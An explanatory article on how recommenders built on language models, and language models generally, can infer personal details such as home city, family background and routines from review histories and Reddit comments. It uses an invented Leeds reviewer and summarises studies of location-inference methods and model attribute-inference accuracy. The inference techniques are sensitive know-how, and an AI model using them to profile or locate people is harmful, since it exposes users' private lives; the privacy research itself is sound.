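# How language models in recommendation systems infer a user's home city and other personal details from past reviews

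## Review histories and recommenders built on language models

A recommender is a system that predicts which items a person will like and uses those predictions to choose what to show them. Online shops, map services, hotel sites and video platforms all use recommenders, and many also invite people to write reviews. A person's review history is the set of all reviews written from one account, along with the items, star ratings and dates. Recommenders have long used it as evidence of taste. In the last few years, some have begun to pass it to a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to answer questions and write. The model can use the text of the reviews as well as the ratings, and what people write about places such as dentists and gyms tends to reveal personal details as well as taste.

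### Learning from ratings alone

Older recommenders mostly ignored the review text. They worked from a large table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating wherever a user had left one. Nearly all the cells in such a table are empty, and the recommender's job is to guess what belongs in them. The standard technique, collaborative filtering, leans on other people: if users who liked the same three cafés as someone also liked a fourth, the fourth is a good bet. In a common version the system gives each user u a short list of numbers p(u), gives each item i a list q(i) of the same length, and computes

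predicted rating = μ + b(u) + b(i) + p(u) · q(i)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b(u) is how generous this user tends to be, and b(i) is how well liked the item is. The last term multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts all these numbers until the predictions come close to the ratings already in the table. Nobody decides what the entries mean, but one might come to track price and another spiciness. Where the items are local businesses, some entries will probably track location, because people rate what is near them.

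*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes known weaknesses of this design. The design represents each user and item only as an ID, so it misses the meaning of text and performs poorly on users or items that have no ratings. The survey divides newer systems into those where the language model produces the recommendations itself and those where it prepares material for a conventional recommender. Both can be called LLM-based recommenders, as long as a language model reads the user's data at some stage.

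### An invented reviewer

These systems are easier to follow through one person's review history. The reviewer below and her reviews are invented.

| What she reviewed | When | Stars | What she wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist, Leeds | March 2025 | 5 | "Fitted me in the same day when a filling came out." |
| Dry cleaner, Leeds | May 2025 | 3 | "Fine, but they lost a button." |
| Hotel, Lisbon | August 2025 | 4 | "Quiet room. Breakfast stops too early." |
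| Second hotel, Lisbon | Same week | 2 | "Moved here for the last three nights and the air conditioning was broken." |
| Café, Leeds | October 2025 | 5 | "Handy on the school run. The dumplings are nearly as good as my babcia's." |
| Snow shovel | January 2026 | 4 | "Light, and the handle hasn't bent yet." |
| Gym, Leeds | February 2026 | 4 | "I'm here every Friday. The showers could be warmer." |
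| Curry house, Leeds | April 2026 | 5 | "Best dhansak I've had. Ask for it hot." |

"Babcia" is the Polish word for grandmother. The reviewer has never written where she lives, and the word "Leeds" comes only from the businesses' listings. Few real accounts would include reviews of both hotels and a shovel, since different sites tend to collect them, but the mixture lets one history represent both map services and shops.

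### Three ways to use the text

The most direct way to use past reviews is to put them in the prompt, the text that a language model receives with each request. *Leveraging LLM Reasoning Enhances Personalized Recommender Systems* (Tsai, Kraft and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a four-part prompt that explained the rating scale, gave the user's history, described a new item and set the task. Each entry in the history held the item's details, the stars and the full review. The model returned a short passage of reasoning and a predicted rating from 1 to 5. For the invented reviewer, the prompt would include all eight rows of the table and the listing for, say, a new noodle bar. The model would return a few sentences on why she might like it, and perhaps a rating of 4.

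Including the review text made the rating predictions much more accurate. The researchers used Amazon customers with four to ten past purchases and built a test set with equal numbers of each rating, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. With all the data, including review text, Google's PaLM 2-M model picked the exact rating for 37% of beauty products and 40% of films and television programmes. Without the review text, it managed 21% and 28%, slightly worse than predicting each user's average. PaLM 2 is long out of date, and the even spread of ratings is artificial (more than 60% of the real ones are five stars), so the size of the gap may not carry over to a working service. Still, the result gives companies an obvious reason to send the model the review text.

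Asking the model to reason before answering helped about as much. When Tsai and colleagues dropped that step, accuracy fell to 23% and 29%. The reasoning also describes the customer in writing. One sample describes a user who likes "inspiring and thought-provoking" films, which is harmless enough, but nothing in the set-up limits the reasoning to the customer's tastes.

A model can also use a history in its prompt to produce more than a rating. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from years of real Amazon reviews and asked 14 models for a rating, a ranking of candidate items, a review title, and a whole review in the user's style. Some of these histories run to about 400,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Sending them with every request is slow and expensive.

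The second arrangement therefore uses a written user profile. A language model reads the review history once and writes a short description of the person. From then on, the recommender uses that description, along with some candidate items, to produce a ranking or a piece of text. For the invented reviewer, the profile might read, "Parent in Leeds, probably from a Polish family. Goes to the gym on Fridays. Likes spicy food and quiet hotels." A noodle bar's recommender could use about half of that, and any mistake in the profile will affect every later request made for her.

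It is unclear whether shortening the history reduces accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared full histories with several memory methods that store and compress them. One of these, Mem0, keeps short extracted notes, which makes it similar to a written profile. On books, GPT-5's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.33 stars with the full history and 0.42 with Mem0, but it ranked books somewhat better with Mem0. Claude 4 Sonnet did better on both tasks with Mem0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on both. These models date from 2025, and their ranking scores on books were poor with every method.

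In the third arrangement, the language model turns text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, instead of writing something a person could read. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A second model, often a descendant of the rating-based kind, combines the embedding with its own lists of numbers for users and items to produce a score. Wang and colleagues describe this mainly for item descriptions, where it helps with new items that nobody has rated, but the same encoder works on a user's reviews. The invented reviewer's line about dumplings would have an embedding similar to that of a stranger's review of a pierogi bar, even if the two shared hardly a word. An engineer couldn't see "Leeds" or "Polish" in the embedding, but another small program trained on many embeddings might recover either.

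### The public datasets

Most research on review-based recommendation uses a few public datasets. McAuley's *Recommender Systems and Personalization Datasets* documents Amazon Reviews and two versions of Google Local, which contains Google Maps reviews. Yelp, an American site for reviews of local businesses, releases its own. When Yelp (2017) announced the Yelp Open Dataset for personal and educational use, it had almost 5 million reviews from 12 metropolitan areas. The later version listed by Google Dataset Search has nearly 7 million from 11. There is no equivalent standard dataset for Tripadvisor, and researchers have used several collections that they or others scraped from the site.

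| Dataset | Reviews | Where the item is | Where the reviewer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp Open Dataset | 6,990,280 | Metropolitan area | No field |
| Amazon Reviews 2023 | 571.54 million | None, as items are products | No field |
| Google Local 2021 (US only) | 666,324,103 | Address and coordinates | No field |
| Google Local 2018 | 11,453,845 | Address and coordinates | No field in the reviews; a separate user file exists |
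| Tripadvisor collections | Varies | Hotel or restaurant location | In some, if the member chose to display it |

The Yelp entry is based on the description of the user file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The description lists name, review count, joining date, friends, votes, fans and average stars. The 2018 version of Google Local is worth checking for home towns. Its reviewer IDs come from Google+, Google's defunct social network, where people could list the places they had lived, so the user file may include a home town for those who filled one in.

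These collections mostly don't record where reviewers live. To score a model's guess, a researcher has to ask the reviewers or infer their homes from the same reviews, and inferring them partly assumes what is being tested. Yelp's limited coverage can also mislead. Ten of its areas are in the United States and one is in Canada, according to San José State University's *new version of the yelp dataset* (2022). If the invented reviewer had reviewed two restaurants on holiday in one of the American areas, the data would contain only those two reviews and nothing from Leeds. Tsai, Zhang and their colleagues all used Amazon data, where items have no address, so their results give little evidence of how much a map service gains from knowing where someone's reviews cluster.

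### What services say they use in 2026

Companies use reviews in two different ways, and they tend not to distinguish them in their announcements. They can use everyone's reviews to learn about a hotel, or one person's reviews to learn about that person. Only the second use relies on a review history, and of the four companies covered below, only Google plainly says it does this.

According to Google's help page for Maps, the app's AI features can personalise answers using "Reviews, ratings and photos you posted for places", along with searches, directions, saved places and past conversations with Ask Maps, the conversational feature. This personalisation is available only in some countries, and users can switch it off with the Personalized Recommendations setting. The launch post, Google's *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini*, mentions only the places people have searched for or saved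 as examples of what shapes the results.

Amazon's assistant Rufus became Alexa for Shopping on May 13, 2026. Its account memory draws on a customer's shopping activity and on things the customer has told it, such as having sons aged five and eight or a golden retriever that sheds. Amazon said in its launch announcement that Rufus helped over 300 million people in 2025 and that customers can ask the assistant what it knows about them. Neither the description of the memory nor the announcement includes a customer's own reviews among the personal data, although the assistant uses reviews in general to learn about products.

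Yelp and Tripadvisor disclose less. Yelp (2026) announced a new AI model that personalises the home feed of its iPhone app, but did not say what user data the model uses. Tripadvisor's *How AI Is Changing the Way We Plan Travel* (2026) describes hotel and activity suggestions inside Anthropic's assistant Claude that are based on millions of travellers' reviews, and Tripadvisor's App Store listing promises recommendations based on the places a user has saved. Either company may also use individual users' review histories without saying so publicly.

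### Stated details, inferred details and preferences

A stated detail is a personal fact that the reviewer wrote outright. The invented reviewer wrote that she is at the gym every Friday and does a school run. An inferred detail is one that a model concludes, rightly or wrongly, from the history without her having written it. The plainest example is that she lives in Leeds, which a model would infer largely from the dentist and the dry cleaner, since few people travel far for either. That she has a child is also inferred, though it is close to a stated detail, because an aunt or a childminder might do the same school run. A preference is a like or dislike that affects what she would choose, such as a liking for hot curry or a quiet room.

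A detail is labeled stated or inferred according to whether the reviewer wrote it, not whether it is true. A stated detail can become outdated, as when her gym membership lapses, and an inferred home city may be correct. One sentence can also contribute to both kinds of detail. If she writes that she goes to a gym every Friday, a model can combine that with the address in the gym's listing to infer where to find her on Fridays, which she never wrote.

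Distinguishing stated details, inferred details and preferences matters because the usual advice covers only stated details. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* tells customers who do not want the company to use sensitive personal data not to share it with the assistant. This helps little with conclusions a model draws from ordinary remarks. *Privacy in LLM-based Recommendation* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2024) warns that language models can infer a user's attributes from past interactions even when these contain no explicit private information. Amazon also asks shoppers for some details directly through its "Tell us about you" feature, so the assistant need not rely only on guesses from browsing, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Preferences are a separate case because a recommender needs them to make recommendations.

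The remark about dumplings is hard to classify. It expresses a preference, which a recommender could store as "likes dumplings", but it also states that she has or had a grandmother whom she calls babcia, the Polish word for grandmother. It is safer to treat "her family is Polish" as inferred, because she never wrote that, and the word could have come from a step-grandmother or from a childhood spent next door to a Polish family. Counting it as stated is also reasonable, since a Polish reader would say she has practically told us, and translating a word is not usually considered inference. That she speaks Polish is a less certain guess from the same word, and that Polish was her first language is less certain still.

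## How a set of reviews reveals where someone lives

The word "babcia" is one clue about the reviewer's family, but nearly everything else in her review history can help a program guess where she lives. This includes the addresses and dates the site attaches to each review. A program can use much of this evidence without reading the text of her reviews.

### Six kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | Home | Language | Habits |
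|---|---|---|---|
| Places reviewed | Five of her eight reviews are of Leeds businesses | Probably English | Takes holidays abroad |
| Kind of business | Dentist and dry cleaner suggest a resident, hotels a visitor | Nothing | Uses a gym and eats out |
| Timing and repetition | Leeds reviews span 13 months, Lisbon reviews one week | Nothing | Gym on Fridays, travel in August |
| Personal remarks | The school is probably near the café | "Babcia" suggests some Polish | Passes the café on school days |
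| Dialect and choice of language | "Fitted me in" and "school run" are British phrases | Fluent English | Nothing |
| Local knowledge | She knows which route the café is handy for | Nothing | Perhaps a regular at the curry house |

The café remark appears in two rows because it both mentions her routine and shows that she knows the area. It is still one piece of evidence, and a model that counted it twice would be overconfident.

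The kind of business helps to separate residents from visitors. A review of a dry cleaner is better evidence that someone lives nearby than a review of a dentist, because some people travel abroad for cheap dental work but few visitors use a dry cleaner. Restaurants serve both groups, so the text of the review matters more. *Behavioral Drivers in High-End Dining* (Burkov, Shalygina and Gorgadze, 2025) compared Tripadvisor reviews of expensive restaurants in St Petersburg and found that tourists cared more about entertainment and views, and residents more about service and food. *Which factors influence locals' and visitors' overall restaurant evaluations?* (Pezenka and Weismayer, 2020) analysed 100,831 Tripadvisor reviews and found that busyness, payment options, atmosphere and location affected the two groups' star ratings differently. These are differences between averages, and many residents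 also care about views.

The timing of reviews helps mainly by showing which city a user reviews repeatedly over a long period. Someone who reviews five Leeds businesses over 13 months and two Lisbon hotels in one week probably lives in Leeds and went to Lisbon on holiday. In *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer*, Drakonakis, Ilia and colleagues (2019) applied a finer version of this idea to Twitter posts that carried coordinates. They assumed that people post from home at varied hours and from work on a schedule. To find someone's home, they took the places where that person had posted on the most weekends and chose the one with the widest spread of posting hours. This method is less useful for reviews, which people may post weeks after a visit.

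Personal remarks are the easiest evidence for reviewers to leave out. In *Minimizing Mindless Mentions*, Stax, Slokom and Larson (2022) annotated an Amazon review of a chair to show how much personal detail people add. The reviewer wants to convey that the chair is easy to assemble and suits people of different sizes, but she also mentions that she is a 63-year-old woman, is 5'5", has arthritis in her hands and has a husband. Stax and colleagues accept that the arthritis may be relevant to assembling a chair. They call the unnecessary details "mindless mentions" and argue that recommenders should edit them out automatically. The review does not reveal where she lives.

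They also tested whether a recommender needs the nouns, pronouns, verbs and numbers in reviews. Deleting all of these from two sets of Amazon reviews removed about 70% of the text. A simple recommender then had to place the right item among its top ten out of roughly a hundred. It succeeded 15% of the time for office products, up from 12% with the full text, and 30% of the time for health products, up from 22%. This is weaker support than it looks, because with the full text the recommender did little better than chance on office products and worse than a plain list of the most-reviewed items on health products. It also used the reviews only to describe products, by pooling everything that customers had written about each one. A language model that reads one person's reviews to learn about that person may well need the deleted words, and Tsai and colleagues found that their model did much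 worse without review text.

The language of a review is easy to detect. Hale (2016), in *User Reviews and Language*, collected 516,641 Tripadvisor reviews of 3,040 London attractions and identified each review's language from the site's translation link. A manual check of 100 reviews found no errors, and the language detector in Google's Chrome browser agreed 99.5% of the time. A quarter of the reviews were not in English. French reviews peaked around the start of May and Italian ones at the end of August. Ratings would be a poor guide to language, because English reviews averaged 4.22 stars and the others 4.29.

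It is harder to infer which languages a person speaks from the language of their reviews. Hale found that only 943 (1%) of the 91,717 people who had reviewed more than one London attraction had written in two languages. Presumably far more than 1% of travellers are bilingual, so most bilingual reviewers must write in only one language on the site. All eight of the invented reviewer's reviews are in English, as a model should expect whether or not she grew up speaking Polish. Without the word "babcia", it would have no reason to suspect that she speaks a second language. Language is also weak evidence of where someone lives, since a review in Portuguese may come from someone in Lisbon, São Paulo or south London.

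Local knowledge is the least tested of the six clues. Liu (2026) took 91 regional experiences from guidebooks, looked for them in Yelp reviews of comparable types of place, and found evidence of 89. This shows that reviews reflect regional differences, but they reflect the region of the place under review, which the listing already gives. Inferring where the reviewer lives requires details a visitor would be unlikely to know, such as which café is convenient for a particular school.

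### Multiplying the clues

The standard way to combine clues is to ask how much more likely each one would be if one answer were true than if another were. Suppose the only question is whether the reviewer lives in Leeds or in Bradford, the neighbouring city. For each clue,

likelihood ratio = P(clue if she lives in Leeds) / P(clue if she lives in Bradford)

A ratio of 4 for the dentist means that a Leeds resident is four times as likely as a Bradford resident to have reviewed a Leeds dentist. If the clues are independent, the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by every ratio. Odds of n to 1 equal a probability of n/(n + 1). The ratios below are invented, and the starting odds are even.

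| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds for Leeds | Probability of Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Dentist | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Dry cleaner | 5 | 20 to 1 | 95.2% |
| Café | 3 | 60 to 1 | 98.4% |

Even odds are a simplification. Leeds is the larger city, so a careful guesser would start with odds slightly in its favor. A real system would also have to consider every other place she might live, though the same arithmetic quickly rules out most of them.

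The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. All three reviews may have the same explanation, which is that she lives in Bradford but works in Leeds, and uses a dentist, dry cleaner and café near her office. Suppose that one Bradford resident in five does this and uses Leeds businesses exactly as a Leeds resident would. The three reviews are then at least a fifth as likely to come from a Bradford resident as from a Leeds resident. The combined ratio therefore can't be more than 5, and the odds can't rise above 5 to 1, or 83%, however many such errands she reviews. Multiplying the ratios to get 98.4% in effect counts the same clue, that she spends her weekdays in Leeds, three times.

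To get past 83%, a model needs evidence that commuting doesn't explain. The school run mentioned in the café review may provide it, because children usually go to school near home. A program that looked only at addresses would miss this evidence.

The same clue can also be strong on one question and useless on another. "Fitted me in" is good evidence that she learned her English in Britain rather than the United States, where people would more often write "fit me in", but its likelihood ratio between Leeds and Bradford is about 1, so it doesn't help choose between them. High restaurant ratings are weak evidence that a reviewer was visiting rather than living in a city. In nearly 71,000 reviews on a Chinese platform, people were at least 13.4% more likely to leave a higher rating as tourists than as locals, according to *Tourists Give Restaurants Higher Ratings Than Locals, New Study Finds*,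 a news item from INFORMS, an association of operations researchers. If that corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.13, it would take about 11 independent high ratings to match the dentist clue's ratio of 4.

### Why harmless reviews add up

A reviewer who rereads each review separately to protect her privacy can't catch what the reviews reveal together. The invented reviewer would have found nothing to delete, since many people have dropped a coat off in Leeds and a complaint about a lost button doesn't identify anyone. But the clues' likelihood ratios multiply, so a clue that barely matters alone can be enough to identify her city when combined with two others.

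Reviews also link different kinds of fact, such as the gym's address and her remark about Fridays. Stax and colleagues point out that users are probably unaware of how personal information accumulates, and that very active users are more exposed. Many people never write enough for this to matter much. In Hale's data, 64% of people had reviewed only one London attraction, although they may have reviewed other places on the site.

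Researchers at MIT and Oxford showed that the location stamps on as few as eight Twitter posts from one day can disclose someone's home and workplace, according to The Living Library's *We know where you live*. Tasse, Sciuto and Hong (2016), in *Our House, In The Middle Of Our Tweets*, measured how accuracy grows with the number of posts. They asked 195 frequent Twitter users in the Pittsburgh area for their home addresses, then tried to find those homes from posts with coordinates. Their best method laid a coarse grid over the map, kept the square with the most posts, divided that square into smaller ones, and repeated the process down to the size of a building. Using only each person's latest usable post, this method came within a kilometre of home for 62% of people. Ten posts raised that to 75%, and a thousand only to 79%.

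We would expect this flattening from the Bradford calculation, since later posts mostly repeat what earlier ones showed. But people can post from home, while the places they review are nearly always elsewhere. Tasse and colleagues got better results after discarding posts forwarded from other apps, such as Foursquare, because people mostly use those apps when they are out. Reviews should therefore reveal someone's city more reliably than their address.

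### Counting places on Foursquare

The closest early test on review-like data used Foursquare, an app where people logged visits to places and left short comments called tips. A group at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil published its first results in 2012, and *Inferring Home Location of Social Network Users from Public Data* (Rocha, 2013) gives the full account. The data, from August to October 2011, covered 13.6 million accounts. Logged visits, called check-ins, were visible only to friends, so Rocha used public data: tips, "likes" on other people's tips, lists of friends, and mayorships, which were titles Foursquare gave to the most frequent visitor to a place over the previous 60 days.

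The main method counted each tip as one vote for the city of the place it described, then guessed the city with the most votes. If the vote was tied, the basic version made no guess. Rocha ran the same vote with mayorships, likes and friends' home cities, and with every combination of them, then compared the guesses with the cities that users had typed into their profiles.

| Evidence used | Users with that evidence | No guess because of a tie | Exact city right, where there was a guess |
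|---|---|---|---|
| Mayorships | 1.81 million | 13.4% | 58.0% |
| Tips | 1.59 million | 12.3% | 57.2% |
| Likes | 1.19 million | 9.1% | 53.9% |
| Friends' cities | 6.97 million | 21.5% | 52.9% |
| All four | 7.15 million | 19.5% | 54.9% |

About half of the wrong guesses from mayorships were within 50 kilometres of the stated city, and many of these were probably suburbs or neighbouring towns. Counting the near misses as correct raises the accuracy to 78.6%, which is the source of the often-repeated result that the study could find about 78% of home towns. That result applies to mayorships, which require repeated visits. Tips, which are much more like reviews, predicted the exact city almost as well.

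More evidence helped, but less than the multiplication above would suggest. The guess was correct for 49.8% of people with a single tip and 65.2% of people with several tips that produced a clear winner. When Rocha required at least five mayorships in the winning city, exact accuracy reached about 72%, and the share of guesses within 50 kilometres rose to 85.9%. Those stricter rules excluded most users. Some of the remaining error may come from the cities users typed for themselves, since nobody checked whether they were true or current.

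Rocha also tried a more elaborate method, which found the people whose activity most resembled the user's and guessed their most common home city. Using the five most similar people, it produced 764,988 correct guesses when it searched all users and 956,715 when it searched only the user's friends. The simple vote produced about 3.2 million using all four kinds of evidence, mainly because it could make a guess for far more people. Andrade (2016), in *Modelos de inferência de localização de residência para usuários do Foursquare*, later combined several methods on the same data and got the exact city right for 70% of users, or more than 5 million people.

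For a smaller group of users, Rocha also estimated where in the city they lived. These users had registered their own home as a place on Foursquare and become its mayor, which gave a true address to check the estimate against. The method averaged the positions of all the places in the guessed city where the person had been active. The result was within 5 kilometres of home for about 60% of the group. People who put their own house on a public map are not typical, so the figure may not hold for other users.

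Rocha left out the text of the tips because it was mostly about general topics such as food and service. The results therefore show how much the list of places reveals by itself, before a language model reads any remark about a school run or a grandmother.

### Hard cases

**Someone who has moved.** Suppose the invented reviewer moves to Bristol in May 2026. A simple vote would still place her in Leeds until she had reviewed six Bristol businesses, which would take more than a year at her past rate. Tasse and colleagues found that 49 of their 195 participants had moved in the previous six months, and their method missed the homes of 19 of them. Using only recent posts was not a solution, because about half of all participants had posted nothing with a location in the month before the survey. Reviews are even less frequent. On Foursquare, half of the users with at least two tips or likes went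 an average of 450 hours (almost 19 days) or more between one and the next. A model that reads the text could do better if she wrote "we've just moved here", but would otherwise face the same delay.

Drakonakis and colleagues built a method that distinguishes home from work, and tested it on 2,047 Twitter users whose key locations they had established by hand. It found the right home for 92.5% and the right workplace for 55.6%. They had precise coordinates and the time of every post, neither of which comes with a typical review. Someone who commutes from Bradford to Leeds would therefore be much harder to place from her reviews than from her tweets. A guess of Leeds would be close, and for many purposes, such as recommending a noodle bar for lunch, it would be more useful than Bradford.

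More evidence can make it harder to identify a frequent traveller's home. In Rocha's data, accuracy rose as the minimum number of tips, likes or friends increased to 50, then began to fall. Rocha suggests that the most active accounts may belong to travellers, celebrities and brands, whose activity is spread all over the world. Tasse and colleagues had three participants who moved between cities so often that "home" had no clear meaning. Students' homes were also ambiguous. Nineteen students gave their family's address when the researchers wanted their campus address, and the researchers corrected the answers by hand. Even then, the method picked the family home for four students. Those results are hard to call simply wrong, since the students themselves disagreed with the researchers about where they lived.

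Suppose the invented reviewer shares her account with her husband, and he wrote the reviews of the café and the gym. The guess of Leeds would still be correct, because they both live there. But the Polish grandmother and the Friday workouts would be his, while the dentist visit would still be hers. A profile that treated the two as one person would give her a language she may not speak and a weekly routine she doesn't follow. This kind of error affects individual attributes but not ones the household shares, and it would be difficult to detect, since all eight reviews are consistent with a single writer.

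The reasoning so far assumes that a review records a visit. In *Did the Writer Actually Visit the Location?*, Yamamoto, Ouchi and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on Japanese reviews from Yahoo!Loco, a local listings service. They linked reviews from January 2023 to their writers' phone location records, and labelled a review "visit" if the writer had passed close to the place. Among users with enough location data to judge, 45,943 reviews got that label and 3,498, about 7%, did not.

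They then balanced the two groups and tested how well people and models could tell them apart from the text alone. The test compared human judges, an 8-billion-parameter Japanese version of Meta's Llama 3 without extra training, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method that learned a weight for each word from thousands of labelled examples. The F1 scores below combine the share of relevant reviews that each one found with the share of its selected reviews that were relevant. The maximum is 1.

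| Judge | F1 on real visits | F1 on reviews without a visit | Share of no-visit reviews it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.72 | 70% |
| People | 0.66 | 0.39 | 33% |
| Llama 3 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 5% |

The language model classed almost every review as based on a visit, even after being shown three examples, and people tended to do the same. The word weights suggest that both overlooked differences in wording. Reviews based on a visit more often used concrete words such as "staff", "lunch", "buy" and "a little", while the others used "sightseeing", "scenery", "very" and "by all means" more, which sound more like a brochure.

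The size of the gap is uncertain. The human judges were the researchers themselves, and the language model was small even for 2025, so a current one might do much better. The labels are also uncertain. The location records and reviews both came from January 2023, so someone who visited a hot spring in December and reviewed it in January could be in the no-visit group. Some of the holiday vocabulary may come from real trips like that. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that some no-visit labels may be wrong, but consider this unlikely for users with this much location data.

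Some false reviews distort a guess about someone's home more than others. If the invented reviewer had never stayed at the second Lisbon hotel, a model would still place her in Leeds. If she had given the dental practice five stars as a favour to a friend who owns it, that review should no longer multiply the odds by 4, but a model that treated it as sincere would still apply that factor.

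## How accurately language models infer personal details from text

The simple vote on Foursquare, which counted only the places in users' tips, identified the exact home city of 57% of the users it could place from those tips. A language model can also use what people wrote. Most tests of how much a model can infer from writing use Reddit comments instead of reviews, and many of the reference answers in those tests are themselves guesses.

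### Inference and memorisation

Attribute inference is the prediction of a person's attributes, such as home city or age, from data about them. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, define it for text. They start with a set of users u, the text t(u) that each has written, and a list of attributes a. Each user has a true value y(u, a) for each attribute, such as "Leeds" for home city. Someone puts the text into a prompt, and the model M returns a guess for each attribute:

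guess(u, a) = M(prompt(t(u)), a)

accuracy = number of guesses that equal y(u, a) / number of guesses scored

An attacker tries to choose the model and prompt that maximize this accuracy. The definition applies equally well to review histories and forum posts. Under it, finding a detail stated in the text counts the same as inferring one that isn't. It also assumes that somebody knows y(u, a), an assumption that causes most of the problems in practice.

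A model can also reveal personal facts through memorisation, by repeating something from its training data. If a web page in that data gave the invented reviewer's address, a model could repeat it without using her reviews. Memorisation can expose only people who appear in the training data, whereas inference works on any text in the prompt, including a review that a new user wrote this morning.

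It can be hard to tell whether a model is inferring personal details or recalling them when the test material is public and old enough for the model to have trained on it. To check for recall, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave several models the beginning of each of 720 longer comments from their data and asked for the exact continuation. The models reproduced two well-known jokes, 13 web addresses and a few other widely copied passages, but none of the other text. This rules out word-for-word recall, at least for the models they could test, which did not include Anthropic's.

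### The 2023 Reddit study

That check was part of the first broad test of how well ready-made language models infer personal attributes. Staab and colleagues randomly sampled 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They used only comments from 381 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that seemed likely to reveal something personal, such as those for Houston, breastfeeding and beards. Most profiles were short, and the longest ran to about four and a half pages.

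Two of the researchers read the profiles and labelled whichever of eight attributes they could work out. They scored each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard the attribute was to infer. They could see which subreddit a comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. This gave 1,184 labels, and the main test used the 1,066 with a certainty of at least 3.

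The models received only the comments and their dates. The prompt described the task as a guessing game, with instructions to act as an expert investigator, reason step by step, and then give three guesses per attribute, in order. Top-1 accuracy is how often the first guess is right, and top-3 accuracy is how often any of the three is right.

One of the study's examples is a comment about a bad junction on the writer's commute: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver turning right waits on the left side of the road to keep the tram tracks in the middle clear. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for the manoeuvre. The word "commute" also suggests that the writer is a resident, not a tourist. The comment names no place, so an anonymiser that searched for place names would find nothing to remove. The researchers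 wrote the comment themselves, modelling it on real ones to protect the people in their data.

GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was correct 95.2% of the time. Meta's small Llama 2 7B was correct on its first guess 51% of the time, and the larger 70B version 66% of the time.

| Attribute | Labels tested | First guess right |
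|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Current location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The location result is striking because the model had to name a place without a list of options. But it is not a home-city accuracy. The labels were only as precise as the labellers could make them, so if a label was "United Kingdom", a guess of "London, UK" counted as correct. (A vaguer guess than the label, such as Ohio for someone in Cleveland, did not.)

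Of the original 251 location labels, 73 had the lowest hardness score, which generally means the text more or less contained the answer. To reduce such clues, Staab and colleagues masked every place name, organisation and date that a commercial tool could detect. GPT-4 still got about 55% of the locations right.

The labelling took about 112 hours, which would cost around $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed all 520 profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, which was roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The comparison slightly favours the model, because it ran eight requests at once and did not have to rate how certain it was or how hard each inference was. GPT-4's cost in 2023 was about four cents a person, which would be $40,000 for a million accounts.

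### Human guesses as the answer key

The main objection to these results is that labellers guessed the personal details used to score the models, and nobody checked them with the 520 Reddit users. If a labeller and GPT-4 both inferred from a mention of Swiss military service that a writer was male, GPT-4's answer would count as correct even if it was wrong.

The selection of profiles makes this worse. The subreddits were chosen for being revealing, and the test scored an attribute only when a person had worked it out. The labellers were reasonably sure of a location for 232 of the 520 users, and GPT-4 matched them on 200. That is 86% of the users whose location a person could find, but only 38% of the whole sample. GPT-4 may have been right about some of the other 288 users, but we can't tell from the study.

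Staab and colleagues answered the first part of the objection by labelling about a quarter of the data twice. Where both labellers were reasonably certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes. Only seven of the disagreements were serious, and most of the others differed only in precision, such as Boston against Massachusetts. On the 222 agreed labels, GPT-4's top-1 accuracy rose to 92.7%. This agreement shows that the labels were consistent, but some could still be wrong if the two labellers, who were colleagues, shared a mistaken assumption.

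The researchers' stronger evidence comes from data with independent answers. A 2018 author-profiling competition provided sets of 100 tweets by people whose gender was on record. GPT-4 identified the gender of 1,715 of 1,900 people correctly (90%), against 82% for the best competition entry, though their test sets were not identical. The researchers also gave GPT-4 census records of 1,000 foreign-born New Yorkers with one field missing. It guessed birthplace, income and gender nearly as well as a program trained on about 100,000 such records. These tests make it unlikely that the Reddit result was mostly shared error, but neither checks where a writer lives or addresses the choice of revealing profiles.

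### Results for newer models

Few researchers have set out just to repeat the measurement. The newer figures come mostly from papers about defences, which report how often an attack succeeds on unprotected text before they show how far a defence reduces it. Yan and colleagues report this baseline for three kinds of text: real Reddit comments that they collected and labelled, the 525 synthetic comments that the 2023 study released in place of its real ones, and SynthPAI, a larger set of comments generated by language models imitating Reddit users. The GPT-4 row below comes from the 2023 study, which used its own Reddit profiles.

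| Model | Real Reddit comments | 525 synthetic comments | SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 85.5% | 73.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9% | 68.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 57.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 44.9% |

The table doesn't show that models got worse at inferring personal details. The first row uses different real comments from the other rows. Every percentage that Yan and colleagues report for their real comments matches a whole number of answers out of 70, so their test probably had about 70 labels, and the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro would be four answers. On the synthetic comments, GPT-4 also saw the question that each comment was replying to. GPT-4 had most likely already extracted most of what these texts contain, leaving few clues for a better model to find. All of these models are well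 behind the best ones of late 2026, for which there are no comparable figures.

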